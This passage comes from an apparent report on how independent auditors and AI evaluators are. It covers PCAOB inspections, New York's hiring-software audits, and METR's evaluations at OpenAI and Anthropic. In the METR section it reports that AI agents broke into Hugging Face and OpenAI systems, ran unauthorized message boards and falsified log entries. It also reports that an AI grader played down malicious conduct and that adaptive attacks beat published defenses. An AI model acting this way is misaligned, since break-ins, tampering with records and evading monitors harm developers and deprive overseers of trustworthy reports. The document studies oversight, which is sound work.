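The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 26 percent of the audits it inspected at the four largest firms in both 2022 and 2023. The rate fell to 20 percent in 2024 and then to 8 percent in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37 percent to 5 percent in two years.

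George Kramer, who worked as a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that the audits improved so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. The four reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer thinks the board may have removed findings after firms objected. The law firm King & Spalding had advised that there had "never been a better time" for such challenges.

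Kramer admits that this is speculation. The firms had been improving for several years, and that trend alone would have brought the rate down to between 14 and 17 percent. Critics also thought the old board had grown too large. According to the Cato Institute, its budget rose by 40 percent between 2022 and 2025. The public cannot settle the matter because the law keeps draft reports and the firms' objections confidential.

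An independent team could help by repeating a random sample of the reviews, as it could with the rapid rise in approvals by England's Building Safety Regulator. Audit firms have 30 days to contest a draft before it is published, so changes made at this stage will mostly favor them.

### Auditors who do not notice their bias

The inequality assumes that auditors know the right answer and decide whether to report it. The psychologists Max Bazerman, Don Moore and their colleagues argue that this assumption is often wrong, because auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

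*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore, describes an experiment in which students read the same information about a fictional company for sale. Some played the buyer's auditor and others the seller's. The researchers asked them to estimate what impartial experts would say the company was worth, and rewarded accurate estimates. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30 percent higher on average than the buyers' auditors did.

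Students in a role-play have no training and no professional reputation to protect, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real audits. But they were loyal to a client they had never met, with no fee to lose, whereas a real auditor may work with the same managers for years.

Duflo and colleagues saw their trial partly as a test of whether better incentives could overcome such ties. The same firms reported more accurately when their incentives changed. That is encouraging, but much of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate. An auditor who writes down a dust reading without taking a sample knows the reading is made up. Judging whether an AI model's risks are "acceptable" is more like valuing the company, because the evidence is ambiguous and an evaluator can favor the developer without writing anything false.

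Penalties do not work well against a bias that people do not know they have. Showing evaluators how their judgments differ from those of someone with no tie to the developer might work better, as comparing forms did for King County's food inspectors. This would help little if both evaluators came from the same small group.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Another remedy is to replace auditors before they become too close to the companies they audit. This is plausible, and the evidence that factory auditors found fewer problems on repeat visits seems to support it. When the US Congress was writing the 2002 law, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of making companies change audit firms regularly. Congress did not adopt the idea, but it is mandatory for US audit firms to periodically change the partner who leads each audit.

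Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used PCAOB data to study mandatory changes of audit partner between 2008 and 2014. The data covered 3,300 companies and 2,385 rotations, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, audits did not get worse the longer a partner stayed, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look made them better.

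After a rotation, the audit firm worked more hours for lower fees until the new partner had learned the client's business. Some firms prepared by having the successor shadow the old partner, which preserves knowledge but may also pass on the old partner's assumptions.

Evidence from China is more favorable. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang used normally secret data on the corrections auditors made to clients' draft accounts. They found better audits in the years just before and after a mandatory rotation. A new partner may spot things the old one missed, and an outgoing partner who expects a successor to read the files has a reason to be careful.

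The two studies measured quality differently, and Chinese and American audit firms work under different pressures, so both findings may be right. Ties within the profession may also weaken rotation. CUHK Business School reports that close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors in China have raised doubts about whether rotation works.

Changing the whole audit firm is a more drastic step. Gujarat's old system already required this after three years, and 29 percent of readings were still false. Reports might have been even worse without rotation, but a plant that must change auditors can choose another lenient one.

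In China, an audit partner who rotates off a client must wait out a two-year cooling-off period before returning. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that partners were more likely to return to clients whose accounts had needed larger corrections just before the period ended. The returning partners tended to treat these clients more favorably. Clients that dislike a strict new auditor apparently have some success in getting the old one back, so a two-year break may interrupt the relationship without ending it.

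The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faces the same risk with the resident inspectors it stations full-time at nuclear power plants, and it normally limits them to seven years at one site. An inspector who sees the same managers every day may come to trust them too much, but also knows which pump has failed before and which explanations to doubt. The accounting studies are a weak guide to the right limit for inspectors, because companies' accounts differ less from one another than reactors do, and an accountant who changes clients probably loses less knowledge.

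AI evaluation is closer to the reactor case in this respect. Each developer has its own internal tools, safeguards and training methods, and much of this is secret. An evaluator who had to leave after three years would take away knowledge that few others have. With only three or four qualified groups, each would also soon return to a developer it had already evaluated.

Cooling-off periods can also restrict jobs, for example by barring an evaluator from joining a developer for a year after evaluating its models. This would make a job offer less useful as a reward for leniency, but it would also make evaluation a less attractive career when developers already pay much more. The studies of bank examiners also gave little sign that the prospect of industry jobs made them lenient.

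A regulator could get some of the benefit of rotation without reassigning evaluators. If outgoing partners in China were careful because a successor would read their files, regular review by a second evaluator might make an AI evaluator as careful. The first evaluator could stay with the developer and keep the knowledge gained there.

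## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law deals with racial and gender bias rather than catastrophic risk, but it is the best-documented case so far of an AI audit rule in use, because researchers and state officials have examined the choices of employers, auditors and the agency that enforces it.

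### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

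The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law along with many others. It also licenses nearly 45,000 businesses in more than 40 industries (DCWP, 2025).

An auditor does not count as independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool. They also cannot work for the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit, or have a significant financial interest in either. But the employer can choose and pay the auditor, and DCWP's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that auditors do not need the agency's approval.

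The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's official example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 percent) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52 percent). White applicants have the highest selection rate, so the rate for Black applicants is divided by theirs, giving a ratio of 0.84. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

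Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating that law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.79 for Native American and Alaska Native women, who are 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so auditors could omit them. This exception has a good statistical reason, because one selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. The tool selected seven of these women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But the exception also means that auditors can leave out evidence of disparities affecting the smallest groups.

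### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the tool's score counts for 40 percent of an employer's decision, the law covers the tool when interviews count for 35 percent and résumés for 25, but not when interviews count for 45 and résumés for 15. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different legal duties, and applicants cannot see the weights.

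*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) examined public comments on the draft rules and found that software vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups warned that the word "substantially" would let employers declare themselves exempt.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested what an applicant could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

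These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might be breaking the law by using a tool without an audit or by keeping a bad audit secret. It might also have posted the audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation because they do not know whether the law applies to that employer.

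When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits the students had missed, so the searches undercounted audits somewhat. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, and employers of warehouse or restaurant staff may behave differently.

The audits that employers published were suspiciously favorable. Of 386 impact ratios in 13 different reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

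Employers have a financial reason to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. If an employer had a one in 50 chance of paying that maximum, its expected fine would be about $11,000 a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue.

This also makes it hard to tell from the published ratios whether auditors go easy on the companies that pay them. The published reports would look much the same if the audits were honest but employers hid the ones with bad results.

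### What auditors made of the job

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. They had invited 42 people, and some auditors who had published reports declined, so the interviews may not represent the whole auditing industry.

The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor does. Some prepared companies for audits, some ran the tests and wrote the reports, some also advised clients on reducing bias, and some certified that an audit had been done properly. Two refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should never give advice. Others saw no conflict, and one made the usual argument for cooperative inspection, that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit.

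Many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with, and two worried that the fee could compromise an auditor's independence. Two others said that consulting on responsible AI paid better than audits. An auditor who hopes to sell a client such advice has a reason to avoid a harsh report. US law bars accountants from selling certain other services to listed companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no equivalent rule. Interviewees also reported that some employers had used their own staff from another department as auditors, which the city's definition of independence appears to forbid.

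Auditors often struggled to get the data they needed. The law places its duties on the employer, but the software vendor may hold the records. Vendors cited trade secrets or confidentiality agreements as reasons not to share them. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex. One assumed half of its applicants were women because about half of Americans are. The city prohibits inferred data, but auditors said some people still guessed applicants' race and sex from their names.

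The guidance also let auditors choose much of the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

Honest auditors could reach different results for the same tool because New York City lets them limit the data to one region or period if they explain why. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs in each of two regions. The tool selects 50 men and 50 women in the first region, and 50 men and 30 women in the second. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 1.0 in the first region, 0.6 in the second and 0.8 in both together. All three ratios are calculated with the required formula, so to make audits comparable, the city would also have to specify which data to use.

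### An agency that waited for complaints

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints from the public. This was unlikely to work well, because an applicant who never received a notice may not know that software was involved. DCWP's guide also asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the hotline often sent callers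 to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring software.

Complaints were extremely rare, and DCWP had not tried to find out why. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the agency no power to start its own investigations. The Comptroller disagreed, and the law's text does not require a complaint before enforcement. DCWP said it lacked the resources to do more. Waiting for complaints is a good example of the coping Lipsky described, because it kept the workload small without staff having to turn anyone away.

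### One problem or seventeen

DCWP reviewed 32 companies that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as having published audits, and it found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results.

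This directly measures inconsistency and supports the prediction that enforcers reach different findings on the same facts. The two offices disagreed about roughly half of the companies if each of the 17 problems was at a different company, and about fewer if some companies had several problems.

The difference in the totals suggests that DCWP was lenient, or at least searched much less thoroughly. But the Comptroller found only potential violations, and officials who audit another agency have their own reason to find fault. DCWP did not agree to investigate all 17, so it is unclear how many were real. Even if only eight were real, DCWP missed at least seven.

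The two offices probably differed more in effort and expertise than in how they read vague terms. DCWP had a formal enforcement workbook and could have consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. According to DLA Piper, it did not use the workbook or consult that office when deciding whether these companies had broken the law. The Grenfell surveyor's department likewise had useful information that did not change his decision.

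DCWP's choice of companies also supports the prediction that enforcers come to focus on what is easy to examine. All 32 had published an audit, so staff could check them from a desk. They were probably also among the most law-abiding employers in the city. The review could not catch employers that used a tool and published nothing, which would be the worst violators.

The case is weaker evidence that time pressure reduces findings. DCWP was short of resources and found little, as the theory predicts, but there is no comparison with a period when it had enough staff. A staff shortage also does not explain why DCWP did not use the expertise available to it.

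### The city's response

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is not very reassuring, because the law makes such evidence hard to find and the agency had done little to look for it.

DCWP still accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, and more use of the technology office. Staff would monitor whether companies renewed their audits each year, and could interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools. But DCWP declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process to find violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect tougher enforcement, but even their account shows that the agency kept relying on complaints.

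DCWP gained capacity in 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased its budget and staff, and it now has a Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that his AI strategy emphasizes enforcing the city's existing laws.

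These changes weaken DCWP's argument about resources. But the new staff will also handle hidden fees, personalized prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, which all affect more New Yorkers than hiring software does and probably produce more complaints. The city could test whether enforcement of Local Law 144 has improved by having DCWP and the Comptroller separately review another sample of employers, including some that have published no audit.

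### From hiring rules to safety rules

None of these studies compares small employers with large ones, so they can't show whether weaker companies get harsher treatment. The case partly supports the prediction that rules produce paperwork more than compliance. The law requires audits, summaries and notices, but nobody can tell whether discrimination has fallen. However, one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. That employer did change its behavior, though the human reviewers who replaced the software may be more or less biased than the software was.

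Some of New York's difficulties should be smaller for regulators of frontier AI. DCWP had to find out which of the city's many thousands of employers used a certain kind of hiring software, whereas a safety regulator can easily name the main frontier developers. A specialist body such as the UK AI Security Institute also has far more technical knowledge than a consumer protection agency. DCWP's experience is a better guide to what national authorities in Europe will face, because they will oversee many ordinary businesses.

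Null compliance could still arise in safety regulation wherever developers decide for themselves whether a duty applies, as they do with incident reports in California. Complaints would help even less than they did in New York, because the only people who see a dangerous test result may be the developer's staff and an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement.

Safety auditors will also have more room to disagree. New York gave its auditors a single formula, and they could still get different answers by choosing different data, but no comparable formula exists for deciding whether a model's safeguards are adequate. A candid safety audit could be used against a developer in court, just as a bad impact ratio could be used against an employer, so a law that requires developers to publish audits needs a way to detect missing ones. For example, it could require auditors to send every finished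 report directly to the regulator.

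## Evaluators, red-teamers and compliance staff at frontier AI companies

There is less evidence on the people who check frontier AI companies than on New York's hiring audits. Much of what outsiders know about evaluators comes from the evaluators' own notes on the terms they worked under. For red-teamers, there are some statistics on how often graders agree. Evidence on the companies' own staff comes from interviews, leaks and resignation statements.

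### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of an evaluator's working conditions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who was under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits.

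The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already recommended for such investigations. OpenAI added the other, about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the models' misbehavior. That question is reasonable, though the answer could move some of the blame from OpenAI to the people who designed the test. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

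OpenAI also limited the investigation to events from June 26 to July 13. This excluded its models' use of unauthorized message boards, which began in May, and their further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI gave reasons for both dates. The team's data supported July 13 as the end of the attack on Hugging Face, but checking OpenAI's reason for starting on June 26 was out of scope.

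On the first visit the team had about 80 activity logs selected by OpenAI, then about 200 more, and it told OpenAI that it could not draw confident conclusions. It offered to proceed if it could describe the gaps, and OpenAI at first preferred this to spending time on a fuller set. After the second visit the team estimated that its logs covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated the share at roughly 30 percent. It then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 logs, chosen by a simple text search. The final set covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the models' main message board. The team did not learn until the third visit that some of the logs contained falsified entries.

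OpenAI did not have to invite the team back, and the extra visits count in favor of cooperation between evaluators and developers. They also show how much the result depended on OpenAI's goodwill, since a less forthcoming company could have held the team to the original two days without breaking any agreement.

The logs were far too long for three people to read, so the team handed most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR describes these agents as often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data when it drafted a figure, and the team did not notice for some time. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the team had to take much of it on trust. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the break-in, so the team could not rule out that it was lying about what happened.

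OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It also gave feedback that led the team to change the text's structure, emphasis and tone. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

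METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, METR adds that the team knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. This concern affected its judgment calls while it was drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR still stands by its substantive conclusions.

One of the six predictions is that enforcers soften their findings when they depend on the organization they audit. The footnote is direct evidence of pressure to do so, since an evaluator has little reason to invent an admission that makes its own work look less independent. But it doesn't show which sentences would have been different without that pressure, or whether any difference would have mattered.

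### The right to withdraw quietly

Earlier in the year, METR had tried an arrangement that gave companies less control over the final text. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it monitored them. None had the right to approve the report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval.

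However, each company could leave at any time before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not disclose that it had left. If six companies had joined such an exercise and two had quit after seeing worrying results, the report would look the same as if only four had taken part. New York had the same problem with employers who paid for a bias audit and then did not publish it, except that here the evaluator itself agreed to let companies leave without disclosure, to get them to join.

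Companies could also redact private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high threshold for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

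Leaving out claims one cannot defend is ordinary good practice. The missing comparisons are a greater loss, because readers cannot tell which company's agents pose the most risk and outsiders cannot check whether METR judged all four companies by the same standard.

### Criticism in public

METR depends on AI companies for access but has still criticized them. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion.

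Anthropic's case that the risk was very low rested partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because it was small, its questions were too coarse and such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

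METR also wrote an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, but it published both versions and told readers to use the original. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic could have published only the milder, updated version. The team also worked from more than the public report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists material from an earlier review, including a draft of an internal Anthropic review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

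The pattern repeated in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had also read the private version of that report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The private version put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a correction that readers of the public version could not have made.

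These reviews are good evidence against the prediction that a dependent evaluator simply approves what it is shown, but weaker evidence against the subtler prediction that it criticizes everything except the main conclusion. METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning, survey and choice of words, but both times agreed that risk was low. An honest evaluator would have written the same thing if risk really was low, but so would one that did not feel free to dispute that conclusion.

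### Deeper access, more redactions

The terms vary widely even between engagements with the same company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact anything in it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review relatively lightweight.

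METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a much deeper engagement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They saw internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR again took no money but accepted free tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their models.

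| Published in 2026 | What METR could use | What the company could do to the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May: four companies' internal agents | Internal models and private information | Redact its own private information, or withdraw unannounced |
| August: OpenAI and the break-in | Logs, messages and interviews during six days on site | Redact private information and suggest edits |
| September: Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten working days with the model, plus data from Anthropic | Review and edit the summary |
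| October: misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | Redact anything or veto publication |
| November: speed of Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact private information, though METR could disclose that it had |

In the November assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

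The formal right to veto mattered less than one might expect. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but did not, while in November it redacted extensively under a narrower right, probably because evaluators with deeper access see more trade secrets. If so, deeper access will tend to make evaluators better informed and their conclusions harder for others to check.

That matters because the evidence was open to interpretation. According to Brinsa, most but not all of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks, though a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. People who had worked together for weeks on the same evidence still disagreed, and a reader who cannot see that evidence cannot judge who was right.

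### Whether this counts as oversight

Anthropic announced in October that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto the six evaluators' conclusions. They work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

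Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. It defines independence partly as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR's evaluators arguably meet the financial part of that definition better than the operational part, since they need Anthropic's permission, desks and computers to do their work.

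Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. He objects that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, that free tokens are a form of payment, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. He also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research center with some of them. In his view, the rules that keep accountants independent would disqualify many of these evaluators.

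The objection about tokens is the weakest. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and the $400,000 in credits it used at OpenAI is less than 1 percent of that. By the inequality for auditors who fear losing a client, this is far too little money to make lying worthwhile. But an evaluator could also lose access to unreleased models, which donors cannot replace, so the inequality has to include that loss. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists on its website, the developer took part in 12. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download.

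The objection about social ties is harder to dismiss, because METR's disclosure describes the conditions in which Kwak expected cultural capture. Gyges contrasts METR with bank supervisors, who have state power behind them. New York's bank examiners did have legal powers, as well as secure jobs, but they still deferred too much to the banks. Legal powers would stop Anthropic from expelling METR's evaluators, but would not make the evaluators any less friendly with the people they evaluate.

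*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had not intended to claim that it audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed the material withheld from the public version of the group's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, such as details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. Sato thought the company's review of the text was reasonable because METR did not mean the evaluation to serve as formal oversight. Readers are more likely to be misled by a company that presents such work as a substitute for regulation than by METR's own description of it.

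### What red-teamers and graders count as harmful

Outside evaluators often reach an overall verdict about risk. Red-teamers usually face the narrower question of whether an attack made the model do something harmful, and the people who grade the results disagree with each other.

Researchers often measure this with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

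kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders read the same 100 answers from a model and each mark ten as harmful, but only five answers are on both lists. They also agree that 85 are harmless, so they agree 90 percent of the time. If each had marked ten answers at random, they would have agreed 82 percent of the time on average. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A report of "90 percent agreement" would not show that each grader marked as harmless half of the answers the other marked as harmful.

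In an early study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) found that people often disagreed about whether an attack on a model had succeeded. They had collected nearly 39,000 attacks on Anthropic's models from more than 300 crowdworkers. About 50 of the workers made some 80 percent of the attacks, so the collection largely reflected a small group's idea of what was worth trying.

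For *WildGuard*, Han and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of about 1,700 items. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.72 on whether the model had refused a request and 0.50 on whether its response was harmful. Identifying harm takes more judgment than identifying a refusal, which is usually obvious from the text.

The choice of attacker can matter even more than the choice of grader. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against attacks on language models. Most of the defenses' developers had reported that almost no attacks got through. Attackers who adapted their methods to each defense broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The tests differed because the later attackers put in more effort and knew which defense they faced. But a company that reports only the earlier kind of test will look far safer than it is.

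The August 2026 investigation at OpenAI offers a test of whether two parties searching the same records reach the same results. METR took 15 messages about the attack, looked in its early set of logs for the agent that had written each one, and found three. OpenAI later searched the same logs in more detail and found six. If OpenAI's six included METR's three, the two searches agreed on 12 of the 15 messages, or 80 percent. Chance alone would produce 56 percent agreement, so kappa is about 0.55. The sample is tiny, and the question was only whether a record existed, which should be easier to settle than whether something is harmful. The gap therefore probably reflects effort more than any difference in standards, as in New York's two reviews of the same hiring audits.

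AI graders can also understate misconduct. METR describes a case in which investigators considered an agent's conduct plainly malicious and deceptive. The AI grader that wrote it up did not make this clear, and a second AI grader suggested that the first had overstated the concern. Two copies of one model probably share blind spots, so they may agree with each other and both be too lenient. A high kappa between them would give little assurance that their grades were correct, just as the two food auditors' nearly identical scores did not protect against contaminated peanuts.

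What graders are told to look for also matters, as it did with the Belgian food agency's checklists. The team's first sweep for deception missed the falsified log entries. A later sweep specifically for tampering found them in 96 logs.

Companies also invite outsiders to attack their internal defenses. One METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One employee from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks on a similar test at OpenAI. METR says the testers found several new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Neither exercise had a second, independent team, so nobody knows how many weaknesses different testers would have found.

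Ecologists have a method that can be used to estimate how many weaknesses two red-teamers both missed. Suppose one red-teamer finds ten weaknesses and another, working separately, finds eight, including four of the first person's. The second has found 40% of the first one's list. If the second also found 40% of all weaknesses, there are about 20 in total. The two have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The estimate is too low if both people look in the same obvious places, which is likely when they trained together.

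### Less time to test

Time pressure before releases has been a complaint for several years. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported in the Washington Post that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff.

In April 2025 Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. Testers of GPT-4 had been given six months, and one of them recalled that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI attributed the shorter period partly to more efficient, automated tests. That justifies less time for routine tests, which software can run overnight, but not for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for yet. Both articles relied largely on unnamed people,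 who may have been the most frustrated of those involved.

More recent evidence comes from named evaluators. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten working days for its pre-release evaluation in September 2026. It ran a small number of its own tests but relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and background knowledge of earlier models. METR called the assessment preliminary.

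A company may always have allowed ten days, so the figure doesn't necessarily reflect a cut. But it fits the prediction that people turn their attention to what is easy to reach. An evaluator can read 212 scores supplied by the company under evaluation much faster than it can produce them itself. METR disclosed this, so readers can discount the result accordingly.

The OpenAI investigation allows a rough comparison of what METR's team could do with less and more time. After two days the team had no firm conclusions. After six it had answers to all seven questions and had discovered the falsified entries, though the extra time does not explain all of this progress because the team also had much more data by then. METR had software search every log for twelve kinds of behavior, but even with six days the team did not have time to read and use much of the resulting analysis for three of them,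 including attempts to evade security checks.

This partly supports the prediction that hurried enforcers make fewer findings. But the tired food inspectors filed reports that looked complete, whereas METR's hurried investigators declared what they had not done. A regulator could learn a lot from such declarations if it required them from all evaluators. Otherwise, a company could favor evaluators who declare fewer omissions.

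### Safety staff inside the companies

Employees usually have the best access but little freedom to use it, less than any other group. Early research on them concerned "responsible AI" teams, which dealt mainly with bias, privacy and similar harms. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations. They found that companies mostly reacted to outside pressure such as bad publicity, and that performance reviews seldom rewarded work on preventing harm. Some practitioners did this work on top of their official jobs.

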